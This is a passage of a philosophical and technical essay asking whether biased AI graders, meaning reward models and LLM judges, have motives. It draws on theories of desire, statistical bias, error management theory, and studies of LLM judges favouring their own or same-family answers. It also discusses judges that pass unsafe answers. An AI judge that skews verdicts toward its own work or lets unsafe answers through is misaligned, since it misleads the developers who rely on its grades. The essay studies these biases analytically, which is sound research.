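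A prompted judge would then be playing a grading version of the chat game. If it favoured its own essays, we would attribute this to a false belief about their quality. But the argument from needs can't rule out a second desire, for its own essays to win, because Frankish gives chess computers and language models a desire to play without finding a need behind it. He must rely on his other requirement, that attributing a desire must improve our predictions. By that standard, whether a judge has the second desire is an empirical question.

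Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires. They argue that the models represent the world, but that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. As evidence for such dispositions, they describe a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. The main evidence against stable dispositions is that small changes to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If a model judging essays favoured its own under one prompt but not under a reworded version, it would be hard to see the bias as the pursuit of a goal.

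They suggest two replies to this problem. One is that each conversation produces a new agent with its own desires, so behaviour need only be stable within a conversation. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied behaviour. On the second view, a judge's bias could come from a goal unrelated to essays. A judge that assumes the user wrote the essay might raise the score to please them, and would lower it for a user who had asked for harsh criticism.

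If desires are internal representations with the right effects, evidence of them can come from inside a system as well as from its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think these representations will be easier to check for in language models, because researchers have complete access to the models' internals. But finding a state that represents an answer's length and raises its score wouldn't be enough to show a desire, because the state could be a belief that the answer is longer. To count as a desire, it would have to represent the longer answer's winning as something to bring about.

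### Desire and learning from reward

Timothy Schroeder argues that to desire something is, roughly, to treat it as a reward, so that representing it drives a particular kind of learning. For example, if a child's brain reinforces whatever led to her tasting sugar, the sugar functions as a reward for her.

A finished grader usually doesn't learn from its verdicts. Even if we treated the grader and its training program as one system, agreement with the known verdicts would drive the learning. On Schroeder's theory, that could be a desire to match those verdicts, which is closer to an accuracy goal than to a directional one.

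When a model trains on its own grades, its judgement that an answer is good drives its own learning, which is at least similar to what Schroeder has in mind. However, the training reinforces writing answers that the judge accepts. If this amounts to a desire, it is a desire to produce acceptable answers, not a desire to judge them favourably.

Patrick Butlin separates being an agent from having desires. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that, on his view, an agent is sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, meaning that it can learn to choose actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. A reward model trained on preference comparisons doesn't do this, because its loss doesn't depend on what its scores lead to. A judge trained by reinforcement learning comes much closer, because training gives its early reasoning no separate reward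 and reinforces it when a correct verdict follows.

Butlin holds that to have desires, an agent must also use its goals in practical reasoning and learn a coherent set of them. Millière and Buckner say that most agents built on language models don't meet these conditions, because designers specify their goals. A judge trained to give correct verdicts would therefore be an agent without desires. A bias it picked up accidentally is a harder case. No designer specified it, but a single habit of favouring long programs is hardly a coherent set of goals.

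### Felt attraction

On some theories, desires must involve feeling. On the hedonic theory, for example, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. If AI systems can't be conscious, then on this theory neither a reward model nor an LLM judge has any desires. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, although many think that future systems could be.

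Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could act purely from a sense of duty and take no pleasure in it. But an example from Warren Quinn supports the feeling theorist. Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He isn't after music or news, and he sees nothing good in having the radio on. It seems odd to say that he wants the radios on, even though he behaves exactly as if he did. A grader that always picks the longer answer could be in a similar state.

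Chris Heathwood calls what is missing in such cases "genuine attraction" and argues that it alone contributes to how well someone's life goes. Motivated reasoning may not need genuine attraction, since a person can be compulsively biased. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest a way to understand attraction without consciousness. An agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, and not through habit or some abnormal process. On that account, a reward model has no attractions, but an LLM judge could have some if it reasoned from a goal to a verdict that served that goal.

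### Which theory helps the sceptic

If a theory of desire requires so little that a grader can satisfy it, it undermines the premise that graders have no desires. If the theory also requires felt pleasure, it is doubtful that a directional goal is a desire. For example, the subjects who answered as the car company's lawyer had no obvious reason to feel pleased if the car turned out to be blue.

Schroeder's theory supports the sceptic better. People's wishes to be healthy or to win at trivia are plausibly connected to systems that learn from reward, so their directional goals could count as desires. Once trained, a grader has no such system of its own, so the sceptic can accept both premises without relying on consciousness.

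Suppose, though, that a drug stopped a woman from learning from rewards for one afternoon and changed nothing else about her. If she received an unwelcome medical result that afternoon, she would presumably still look for reasons to doubt it. This suggests that learning at the time isn't what makes her reasoning motivated. Schroeder could reply that she still has the machinery for treating things as rewards, even though the drug blocks its effects, while the grader never had any. That reply preserves the difference between them but makes it less relevant to explaining why either got the answer wrong.

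### Quasi-desires

Philosophers disagree about language models more widely than these theories suggest. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, start from the observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so whatever justifies us in saying that a model answered also justifies us in attributing beliefs and intentions to it. The same argument might show that an LLM judge that grades an essay intends to grade it, but not that it wants the essay to do well.

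At the other extreme, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an output has literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention are behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a judge that writes "7 out of 10" hasn't literally given a verdict, so the question of what motivated it doesn't arise.

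*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common arguments that language models have no mental states, one based on their failures to generalise and the other on how they came to exist. It argues that both tend to assume what they need to prove, and that attributing some mental states to language models may be the natural starting point. This criticism bears on the common argument that reward models only predict labels, since that is all developers trained them to do. Millière and Buckner call the corresponding inference about language models the "redescription fallacy", because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

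In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a vocabulary that lets people discuss these systems without first settling the argument. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief using the interpretivist's definition of belief, on which a system believes something if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing it. Interpretivists offer this as an account of what belief is, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-belief" will mean, and he treats desire the same way.

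A judge has a quasi-desire for its own essays to win if its behaviour lets us interpret it as wanting them to win. Whether it also has a real desire may not matter for explaining its errors. If the quasi-desire would lead the judge to change its verdicts when its interest changed, and to find a new argument when an old one failed, it would explain the judge's errors in the same way that a desire explains a person's. A sceptic could still insist that the judge has no desires, but would have to say what a real desire would add to the explanation.

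Chalmers also thinks that the quasi-agent we talk to is a virtual entity that belongs to one conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. This complicates the idea of self-preference. When an essay written in one conversation is graded in another, the judge is a different quasi-agent from the author, even if both use the same weights. Favouring the essay would then be more like favouring a relative's work than one's own. The favouritism could still be motivated, since the trivia players favoured a partner they had only just been given.

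### Thermostats and bathroom scales

If a motive is only a disposition toward some result, a thermostat has a motive to keep the room at 20 degrees, and a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high has a motive to make people look heavy. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita raises a related objection to interpretivism, that it attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

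As Frankish explains, Dennett thinks it can be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting to maintain a certain state. But a thermostat can't distinguish rooms or temperatures from anything else, so the most we can say is that it believes something is "too something". Dennett also requires the intentional stance to do better than the alternatives, which rules out attributing a motive to the scale. Once we know that its spring is off by two kilos, we can predict every reading, and supposing that it wants people to look heavy adds nothing.

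A biased reward model may have no more of a motive than the scale does. If we could write down how many points it adds for length, headings and a polite opening, we could predict its errors without mentioning a goal. Functionalists can accept this and still defend their reading for other graders, by saying that a grader has a motive only if it can vary how it pursues a goal and is sensitive to what serves that goal.

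The thermostat meets a small part of this requirement. It turns the boiler on when the room cools and off when the room warms up, so its output depends on whether the result has been reached. But if someone disconnects the boiler, it can't try another way to warm the room. A standard reward model doesn't even respond to the result, because it gives a score and gets no information about whether the favoured answer won. Even with that information, it couldn't try another approach. An LLM judge can read what it has written so far as it continues. If it sets out to show that an essay is well argued and finds a contradiction, it could switch to praising the style. If a judge regularly did this for one author's essays and the reverse for another's, it would be hard to describe the pattern as miscalibration.

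Dennett later came to think that minds need something more. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk that develops his late view, argues that real caring requires parts that themselves care in simpler ways. It compares a stereotypical corporation, which still seeks profit after replacing an employee, with a volunteer club, whose goals come from its members and change as they join or leave. A corporation's goal is also easier to fake, because someone could satisfy it by changing the numbers in a spreadsheet. On this view AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, doesn't really care about winning, and language models may not really care about their goals either.

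Graders would probably fail this test too, since a goal that an author can satisfy by padding an essay is very thin. But the test may be too strict for motivated reasoning, since people who play a lawyer in an experiment presumably don't care about the client either. The view is also still functionalist, because it defines the required organisation by what the parts do and allows that something non-biological could have it.

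### A measure of goal-directedness

"Flexible" and "sensitive" are vague, but there are ways to make them more precise. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps us predict its behavior. They take a proposed goal and imagine agents that pursue it with different degrees of reliability but are otherwise as random as possible. They then find the agent that best predicts the real system's choices, and score the system by how much better that agent predicts them than random guessing does.

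For a grader that chooses between two answers, the calculation is short. Let q be the proportion of comparisons in which the grader's verdict serves the proposed goal, and let p be the probability that an imaginary agent gives the verdict that serves it. Measured in bits, the score is

G = 1 + max over p of [q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)].

The best p equals q. If the grader serves the goal half the time, G is 0, because knowing the goal doesn't help predict the grader's choices. G is only 0.03 when q is 0.6, 0.28 when q is 0.8, and 1 when the grader serves the goal every time.

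Suppose a judge always gives its own essay the higher of two numbers. If the higher number always wins, the judge scores a full bit for the goal "my essay wins", but also for "my essay gets the higher number", which a fixed habit would achieve. To separate the two, we could announce in half the contests that the lower number wins. A judge with the fixed habit now makes its essay win only half the time, so its score for the goal of winning falls to 0. A judge that gives its own essay the lower number in the reversed contests still scores 1. One that favours its essay in every ordinary contest but in only 60% of the reversed ones has a q of 0.8 and scores 0.28.

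The switch shows that the judge is biased toward giving its essay the winning score, whether that score is high or low, but not that it wants to win. A judge that wrongly believed its essay was better would also give it the winning score. Telling such a belief from a desire would take an experiment like the trivia game.

Two other features of the measure matter for graders. First, any consistent system can get a full score if the goal is chosen to fit its behavior. A balance that always tips to the left scores 1 for "the left side wins". The measure is therefore informative only if someone proposes the goal in advance and tests it in cases where a simple habit would not achieve it. Second, a system scores 0 for any goal its output can't affect. A judge's verdict can make a finished essay win but can't make it better, so the judge can be directed at the first goal but not the second. Likewise,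 the people with the saliva test could delay accepting the result but could not change their health by waiting. The measure can therefore detect a directional goal, but not the wish that usually lies behind one in people.

### Motives on instruction

Someone can prompt an AI judge to represent a software company and find in favour of the company's product wherever it can. If the judge does this resourcefully and changes its arguments when the evidence changes, it has a flexible disposition toward a favoured conclusion, but it is not obvious that the motive is the judge's own.

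One reason Goldstein and Levinstein give for doubting that current agents have desires is that any desire we attribute to such an agent depends on the goal a user wrote in the prompt. On Frankish's view, finding in favour of the company would be a means of playing the chat game. But many human motives also come from other people or serve some further end. An employee may want her firm to win a contract only because her manager told her to get it, and that desire can still distort her view of the firm's chances.

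Removing the instruction helps show what the motive belongs to. If the bias disappears, it depended on the prompt, and the trained disposition in the weights is to do what prompts ask, not to favour any company. If Chalmers is right that each conversation has its own quasi-agent, the directional quasi-desire could still belong to the original conversation's quasi-agent, which had it from the start. If the bias remains without the instruction, we have more reason to attribute it to the model.

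Motivated reasoning also differs from advocacy. A barrister who argues well for a client she privately thinks is guilty isn't deceiving herself. We could ask the judge, later in the same conversation, to drop the role and say which product is better. If it gives the verdict it would have given without the role, it was only arguing a case. If it still favours the company, that looks more like the people who argued for a position and then moved toward it. Even then, there is a less interesting explanation, which is that language models tend to continue in line with earlier text.

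A prompt that tells a judge it is an impartial expert also assigns it a role. So anyone who dismisses all assigned motives has to dismiss an accuracy goal that comes from a prompt, too.

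## The deflationary reading: a motive as a statistical bias

Suppose a developer has a full list of the points that a biased reward model adds for length, headings and so on, along with the training data that produced those biases. She can then predict the model's errors and explain where they come from. Adding that the model wants long answers to win wouldn't help her predict or explain anything more.

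Deflationists apply the same reasoning to every grader. For example, if a judge favours its own essays only because their wording is familiar, the explanation should cite familiar wording rather than authorship. Each error results from some combination of features, weights and training examples. Deflationists argue that once we know that combination, adding a motive explains nothing more, so we should leave it out.

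Nobody has a complete list of this kind for an LLM judge, which can respond to almost anything in a text. The deflationary reading of LLM judges is therefore partly a prediction about what such a list would look like.

### Bias and random error

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its average value and the true value. For a grader,

bias = E[score − true quality],

where E stands for the average over many gradings. Random error is the scatter of the scores around their own average, and statisticians measure it by the variance.

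Suppose an essay deserves a 6, and two judges, one steady and one erratic, each grade it many times. The steady judge always gives it a 7, and so has a bias of 1 and a variance of 0. The erratic judge gives it a 4, a 6 or an 8 equally often. These scores average 6, so the judge has no bias, but their variance is 2.67. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, point out that the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance. The steady judge's average squared error is therefore 1 and the erratic judge's is 2.67, so the biased judge is more accurate.

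They illustrate this with two ways to estimate what share of a population will catch a disease. One is to use the share in a random sample, which is an unbiased estimate. The other is to treat every possible share as equally likely and then update on the sample, which amounts to adding one imaginary sick person and one imaginary healthy person to it. If the true share is 30% and the sample has five people, the second method's estimates average about 36%, but their average squared error is about 0.025, compared with 0.042 for the unbiased method. The second method pulls estimates toward one half, and nobody would attribute this bias to a desire for moderate answers.

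Hahn and Harris set three conditions for showing that a way of judging has a harmful bias. It has to be wrong on average and across a broad range of cases, and the errors have to do harm, starting with a loss of accuracy. They think most research on human bias fails at least one of these conditions. A few bad verdicts wouldn't show that a judge is wrong on average, because even if its errors are equally likely to go either way, its errors on four essays in a row will all go the same way one time in eight.

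The condition about range matters more for motives. People tend to be optimistic about rare misfortunes but pessimistic about common ones, and they think they are better than their peers at easy tasks but worse at difficult ones. If they believed what they wanted to, they would be optimistic about common misfortunes too. Hahn and Harris think it more likely that people focus too much on themselves when they make comparisons, which looks like optimism in some cases. Similarly, if a judge overrated its own essays on easy topics and underrated them on hard ones, a wish for its essays to win would be a poor explanation.

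### Direction without a motive

Some of an LLM judge's errors seem to lean in one direction. Suppose developers tell a judge to fail any answer that makes false claims about a certain drug. Given an answer about a different drug, the judge identifies it as off-topic but passes it because it contains no false claims about the specified drug. If the judge does this regularly, it will report too few failures, and grading everything again won't help. One could argue that the problem is therefore the direction of the errors, not the judge's reliability, and that calling it a bias misses this.

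The direction of an error can't show that it is more than a statistical bias. The argument is right that directional error differs from random error, but a statistical bias also has a direction, and is what remains after averaging removes the random error. In this example, the direction comes from the judge applying its instructions literally. If the developers had told it to fail every answer that didn't address the question, it would probably have failed this one.

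Random error alone can even produce a bias in one direction. If an essay deserves 10 out of 10, a judge can't overrate it, so any error lowers the score and the average ends up below 10. A similar effect may partly explain the results of experiments from the 1960s that Hahn and Harris review. Subjects saw coloured chips drawn from a bag and judged which of two mixtures the bag contained. They revised their judgements in the right direction, but by less than probability theory required. Psychologists never fully explained this caution.

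### Three ways to pass an unsafe answer

Different causes can lead to the same directional error. Suppose a judge has to decide whether an answer is safe. Before reading it, the judge treats "safe" and "unsafe" as equally likely. The evidence in the answer is twice as likely if the answer is unsafe as if it is safe, so the odds that it is unsafe become 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the judge should flag anything above 0.5, so it flags this answer.

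The judge would pass the same answer if it had a lower prior, the probability it assigns before seeing the evidence. If it expects 30% of answers to be unsafe, it starts with odds of 3 to 7, the evidence doubles them to 6 to 7, and the probability that the answer is unsafe is only 0.46. The judge would also pass the answer if it kept its original prior but discounted the evidence, treating it as 0.9 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.47. Finally, it might estimate the probability correctly, at 0.67, but require more proof before flagging. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold for flagging is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the answer passes.

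Developers who see only the verdict can't distinguish these cases. The table shows what they could learn by asking the judge for a probability before and after it reads the evidence, and by adding a second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength.

| Judge | P(unsafe) before reading | After one piece of evidence | Verdict | After two pieces | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, equal costs | 0.50 | 0.67 | unsafe | 0.80 | unsafe |
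| Low prior | 0.30 | 0.46 | safe | 0.63 | unsafe |
| Discounts the evidence | 0.50 | 0.47 | safe | 0.45 | safe |
| High threshold | 0.50 | 0.67 | safe | 0.80 | unsafe |

A judge has a high threshold for failing answers if it passes one that it rates as probably unsafe. A low prior that answers are unsafe can be detected before the judge reads anything, and enough evidence overcomes it. A judge that discounts evidence becomes slightly more confident that an answer is safe as warning signs accumulate.

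A judge that has already written "safe" may state a low probability of danger to match, so it is better to ask for the probability before the verdict or in a separate conversation. Even then, the stated probability may not be the one that produced the verdict. A reward model doesn't state a probability of danger. If developers turn its score into a safety verdict, they choose the threshold, so any bias in the threshold comes from them.

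A low prior or a high threshold need not be a mistake either. In the simple case where correct verdicts bring no extra benefit, the rule that Hahn and Harris give is to flag an answer when

P(evidence | unsafe) / P(evidence | safe) > [P(safe) / P(unsafe)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

If 30% of answers are unsafe and a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the right-hand side is 2.33, so it is correct to pass an answer when the evidence favors "unsafe" by 2 to 1. Passing it is also correct if unsafe and safe answers are equally common but a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, because the right-hand side is then 3. But reading evidence of danger as weak evidence of safety is a mistake whatever the base rates and however bad each error is.

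None of this shows whether a motive is involved. Someone who wanted the answer to pass might expect it to be safe, dismiss the warning signs or insist on more proof before failing it. People who hoped for good news from the saliva test might have done any of these. The high threshold is the least like self-deception, because the judge's estimate is accurate and only its verdict is biased.

Hahn and Harris divide human judgement in a similar way, into gathering evidence, forming an internal estimate and reporting it. They find little evidence that wanting an outcome directly raises people's estimates of its probability. For example, people's forecasts for the 2002 and 2006 football World Cups looked like wishful thinking, but further investigation suggested that some teams were more salient to them, which affected the information they considered. If errors that look like wishful thinking can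 have another cause even in people, who do have wishes, we should be careful about inferring a wish from a grader's errors.

### The same problem in people

In 1982 Tetlock and Levi argued that no decisive test had been found between cognitive and motivational explanations of people's judgements. Critics in the 1970s had shown that beliefs could explain any result, but Kunda notes that motives could too, at least in studies of how people explain successes and failures. Even when a student blames herself for failing an exam, the explanation could be that she wants to seem modest or that she knows she didn't study. Neither explanation rules out any result until someone specifies which motives or beliefs she has and how they affect her judgement.

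Anderson and Slusher (1986) followed Tetlock and Levi's advice to build a precise model of the process instead of setting the two explanations against each other. In their model, motives influence which knowledge a person draws on, and she then uses that knowledge to explain her success or failure. Such a model lets us ask at which stage a motive acts, much as the table lets us ask this about a judge.

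Kruglanski (2001), in *Motivation and Social Cognition*, thinks psychologists have since found the uniquely motivational effects that Tetlock and Levi called for. Besides arousal and bad feelings, he mentions differences in how persistently and how selectively motivated people process information. The last two have counterparts in an LLM judge, since researchers can measure how much it writes about an unwelcome result and which flaws it mentions. But they would still have to rule out that the judge responded this way merely because the result was surprising.

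Even a randomised experiment can fail to isolate a motive. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that two standard designs in political psychology change other things besides the motive. In one, experimenters describe the same research method but change whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the other, they present the same information with an endorsement from either the reader's side or the opposing side. A voter who learns that her party supports a policy may want the policy to be good, but if she trusts her party's judgement, she also has a reason to think that it is.

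Adding a judge's name to an essay creates the same difficulty, because the name can give the judge an interest in the grade and can also be evidence of the essay's quality.

Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, shows that it can be impossible to tell a motive from a different prior. On one natural way of modelling beliefs, anyone with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a reasoner without the motive who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Suppose a judge starts with even odds, but a wish for answers to pass multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by 3/7. After evidence that favours "unsafe" by 2 to 1, its odds are 6 to 7, the same as those of a judge with no such wish and a prior of 0.3. The two judges also agree after any other evidence, because multiplying by 3/7 before or after the evidence gives the same result.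 Asking them for a probability before they see the evidence won't distinguish them if the wish already affects that answer.

A wish could work differently, for example by making a grader discount each unwelcome piece of evidence. This would produce the pattern in the table's third row, but so would a sincere belief that such evidence is unreliable.

### Looking for what beliefs can't explain

These results rule out only some experiments. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the fact that a rational learner should reach the same belief whatever order she receives information in. A piece of information that creates a motive can influence how she processes the others only if it comes first.

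In one of Little and Nunnari's experiments, people evaluated real ballot propositions and learned about party endorsements either before or after reading reasons to vote for or against them. An endorsement from a subject's own party had more than twice the influence of a positive reason, but that alone doesn't show motivated reasoning. The endorsement didn't matter more when it came first, so they found no evidence that it had changed how people processed the reasons.

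In the other experiment, people argued for or against a proposition, with sides assigned at random. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. So a motive may have influenced people when they had to argue, though not when they merely learned what their party supported.

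Repeating this with an LLM judge and finding an order effect wouldn't be enough to show a motive, because a judge isn't a perfectly rational learner and may give more weight to whatever it reads first. Researchers would also need a control, such as a label that is just as informative about the essay but gives the judge nothing to gain. If both labels had more effect when they came first, a general tendency to give earlier text more weight would explain it. A motive would be more plausible if this happened only with the label that gave the judge something to gain.

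Another approach is to give people information for which the experimenter knows the right response. Little and Nunnari describe a version by Thaler in which each subject gives a median guess, a value she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. She then gets a message, which may be false, that the true value is higher or lower than her guess. Because she considers both equally likely, she has no reason to trust or distrust the message based on its content. Yet people tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. Researchers could try this with an LLM judge by asking it how many of its own answers on a test are correct, but the design works only if the judge's stated guess reflects what it otherwise treats as likely.

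*Bayesian or biased?* also compares people's beliefs with a benchmark, the beliefs an unbiased Bayesian would have reached. It reports that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking held political beliefs closer to that benchmark. This is some evidence against Kunda's suspicion that more thinking can make a directional bias worse.

Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, says most scholars now agree that a successful test has to change the motive itself, and argues that political scientists have yet to do this cleanly. The trivia game came closer because it assigned roles at random. A grader is easier to study in one respect, since researchers can run the same model on the same essay many times, with no memory of earlier runs, and change only what depends on its verdict. But they still have to work out what the grader's interest might be.

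### Useful biases that nobody wishes for

Some directional errors in animals and people may have arisen because they were useful, without anyone wishing for the conclusion. Haselton and Nettle (2006) develop this idea as error management theory in *The Paranoid Optimist*. When one kind of mistake is consistently more harmful than another over evolutionary time, they expect natural selection to favour a bias toward the less harmful mistake.

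An animal sees a long thin shape in the grass, where there are nine sticks for every snake. Jumping away from a stick wastes a little energy. If missing a snake were no worse than that, the animal should jump only when what it sees fits a snake nine times better than a stick. But if missing a snake is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls from 9 to 9/50, or 0.18, and the animal should jump even when what it sees fits a stick five times better than a snake. It will make many mistakes, but nearly all of them will be harmless jumps away from sticks.

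Haselton and Nettle say that an animal adopts a belief, consciously or not, when it behaves or reasons as if the belief were true. Their theory therefore applies to creatures, and perhaps machines, to which we would hesitate to attribute wishes. In one of their examples from human perception, listeners judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than an equally distant sound that is getting quieter. Listeners would presumably prefer an approaching object to be further away, but expecting it too early gives them time to get ready.

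Other examples are easier to confuse with motivated reasoning. Men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. Haselton and David Buss suggested that selection favoured this error because men who made it missed fewer opportunities to reproduce, although wishful thinking seems like an obvious explanation. So the usefulness of a bias, even to the individual who has it, doesn't show that a wish produced it.

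Training can play the role of selection for a grader. If developers penalise a grader three times as heavily for flagging a safe answer as for passing an unsafe one, training favours passing any answer that is less than 75% likely to be unsafe. This bias toward passing answers comes from the penalties and doesn't require the grader to want anything.

McKay and Efferson argue that the theory needs a clearer distinction between biased behaviour and biased belief. An animal can correctly believe that a shape is probably a stick and still jump. In their view, the theory's new claim is that the belief itself can be systematically wrong, and that this can be useful because it produces cautious behaviour. This claim assumes that animals have a limited ability to form accurate beliefs. The distinction also matters for judges. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a judge that underestimates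 danger and a judge that demands more proof can earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the penalties alone which one training will produce.

Error management doesn't rule out motives, though. It explains why a bias exists, but not how the bias works. Selection explains why animals eat, for example, but hunger is still what makes them eat. A bias that evolution or training favoured might likewise work through something like a wish. Deflationists can use the theory to explain useful errors without motives, but it doesn't prove that explanation correct.

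### What a motive has to add

Functionalists can object that calling an error a bias doesn't explain it. If a grader has a bias of 1 toward its own essays, it overrates them by one point on average. A teacher who favours her own essay because she wants it to be good may have the same bias. The statistical description fits both cases without identifying what causes the error. So a deflationist can't defend the deflationary reading just by showing that a grader's error fits the definition of bias.

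Deflationists would answer that the features and weights do explain the grader's bias. But functionalists can reply that knowing how something works doesn't show that it isn't a motive. Simon and Read trace motivated reasoning in people to excess weight in a network as well. Suppose neuroscientists traced a trivia player's high opinion of her partner to particular connections in her brain, and knew how she had acquired each one. Few people would conclude that she hadn't wanted to win. Her wish would still explain her judgement, and the connections would explain how the wish affected it. By the same reasoning, explaining a grader's judgement in this much detail shouldn't automatically rule out a motive.

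I think the deflationist's best reply is that the player's wish allows us to predict things that a list of features wouldn't.

Without examining her brain, we can predict that she would think less of the same man if he were her opponent, and that something similar would happen in a spelling contest or a tennis match. A list of features drawn from trivia games includes nothing about tennis. With the reward model, however, "it wants long answers to win" predicts only what "it adds points for length" does. On this view, a grader's motive has to predict something that the feature list does not.

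Whether that demand is fair depends on what the list includes. If it includes every weight in the model, anyone can predict the next verdict by running the model, and attributing a motive could not improve the prediction. But a perfect simulation of the trivia player's brain would make her motives unnecessary for prediction in the same way. The comparison is informative only if the list is fairly short and the deflationist settles on it before seeing the new cases.

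Hahn and Harris give a related warning about psychologists who rescue a supposed bias by adding exceptions after each failed experiment. With enough exceptions, the bias would appear only on certain dates and with certain experimenters. A deflationist who adds a feature after every surprising verdict does much the same thing, as does a functionalist who keeps inventing new goals.

A motive is sometimes a simpler explanation than a list of separate biases. Suppose a judge makes twelve kinds of error, such as excusing a weak argument because of its style or doubting a test that its own program failed, and all twelve help its own work to win. The list would need twelve entries and wouldn't explain why they all favour the judge's work. If the errors were unrelated and each was equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of all twelve helping would be 1 in 4,096. A single motive would explain the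 pattern and give us reason to expect that a thirteenth kind of error would help too.

A single feature would produce the same pattern as a motive to help the essay, if familiar wording makes everything about the essay look better to the judge. The two explanations predict different results when a high score would harm the essay. The judge will still score it too high if familiarity causes the error, but the error will shrink or reverse if the cause is a motive to help. Researchers can run the same test on a judge that rates risks as less severe when its prompt mentions profit, by keeping the word "profit" in the prompt but making a low severity rating lose money.

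## Evidence from authorship: do judges favour their own work?

Most of the evidence about possible motives in graders comes from experiments on self-preference. If an LLM judge has an interest in anything, its own work is an obvious candidate, and researchers can easily vary both who wrote the work it grades and who it is told wrote it. They have found that many judges rate their own answers above other models'. Functionalists would expect this if judges had a motive to favour their own work, but deflationists would expect it even without one, because different models' answers differ in much more than who wrote them.

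### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed one of two 2024 explanations for self-preference, which is that judges favour their own writing partly because they recognise it. They had language models judge summaries of news articles, and reported that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) builds on this hypothesis. The hypothesis is compatible with a motive, since a judge can't favour work for being its own unless something indicates which work that is.

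Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested instead that judges favour text that is familiar to them, meaning text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. If the n tokens that actually occur had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

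perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens each time. If it gives every token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, explain how a model could come to favour its own work. A model writes text to which it assigns high probability, and it still assigns that text high probability when it acts as the judge. They tested twelve models that write and grade image captions, and all twelve favoured their own. On this explanation, the judge doesn't need to recognise its own captions or have any interest in the result, and it would favour a caption from another source just as much if that caption were equally predictable.

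Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, examined familiarity using judges that never graded their own answers. Judges from four model families, including Llama and Qwen, compared pairs of answers from different families. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. Answers from the judge's own family were also more predictable to it, with an average log-probability per token of −0.69 (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for the rest. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated family preference by 61%.

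Deflationists who attribute the bias to familiarity predicted this connection. A functionalist could say that judges have a motive to favour their relatives and use familiarity to identify them, but the data don't require that explanation. Awuni and colleagues also warn that the 61% isn't a causal share, because the same features might make an answer both more predictable and better by that judge's standards. The judges were also inconsistent, choosing a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

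### Better answers and harder questions

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen's team measured self-preference on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. Awuni and colleagues report that some of this preference was for answers that really were better.

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, a different team, use the combined verdict of three other models as a reference. Their DBG score is the share of contests that a judge awards to its own answers minus the share that the reference judges award to those answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of its contests with Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama, judging the same answers, awarded Qwen 50.0%. That looks like mild self-preference on Qwen's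 part. But the reference judges awarded Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points, and it seems to have slightly underrated itself. (The reference is imperfect too. In a check on 100 questions, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.)

DBG scores were much higher for small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against the same Llama model, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But a small model may be guessing. Suppose the reference judges prefer a small model's answers 8% of the time. If the model can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time. Its DBG score will then be 42 points, even though it has no preference for itself.

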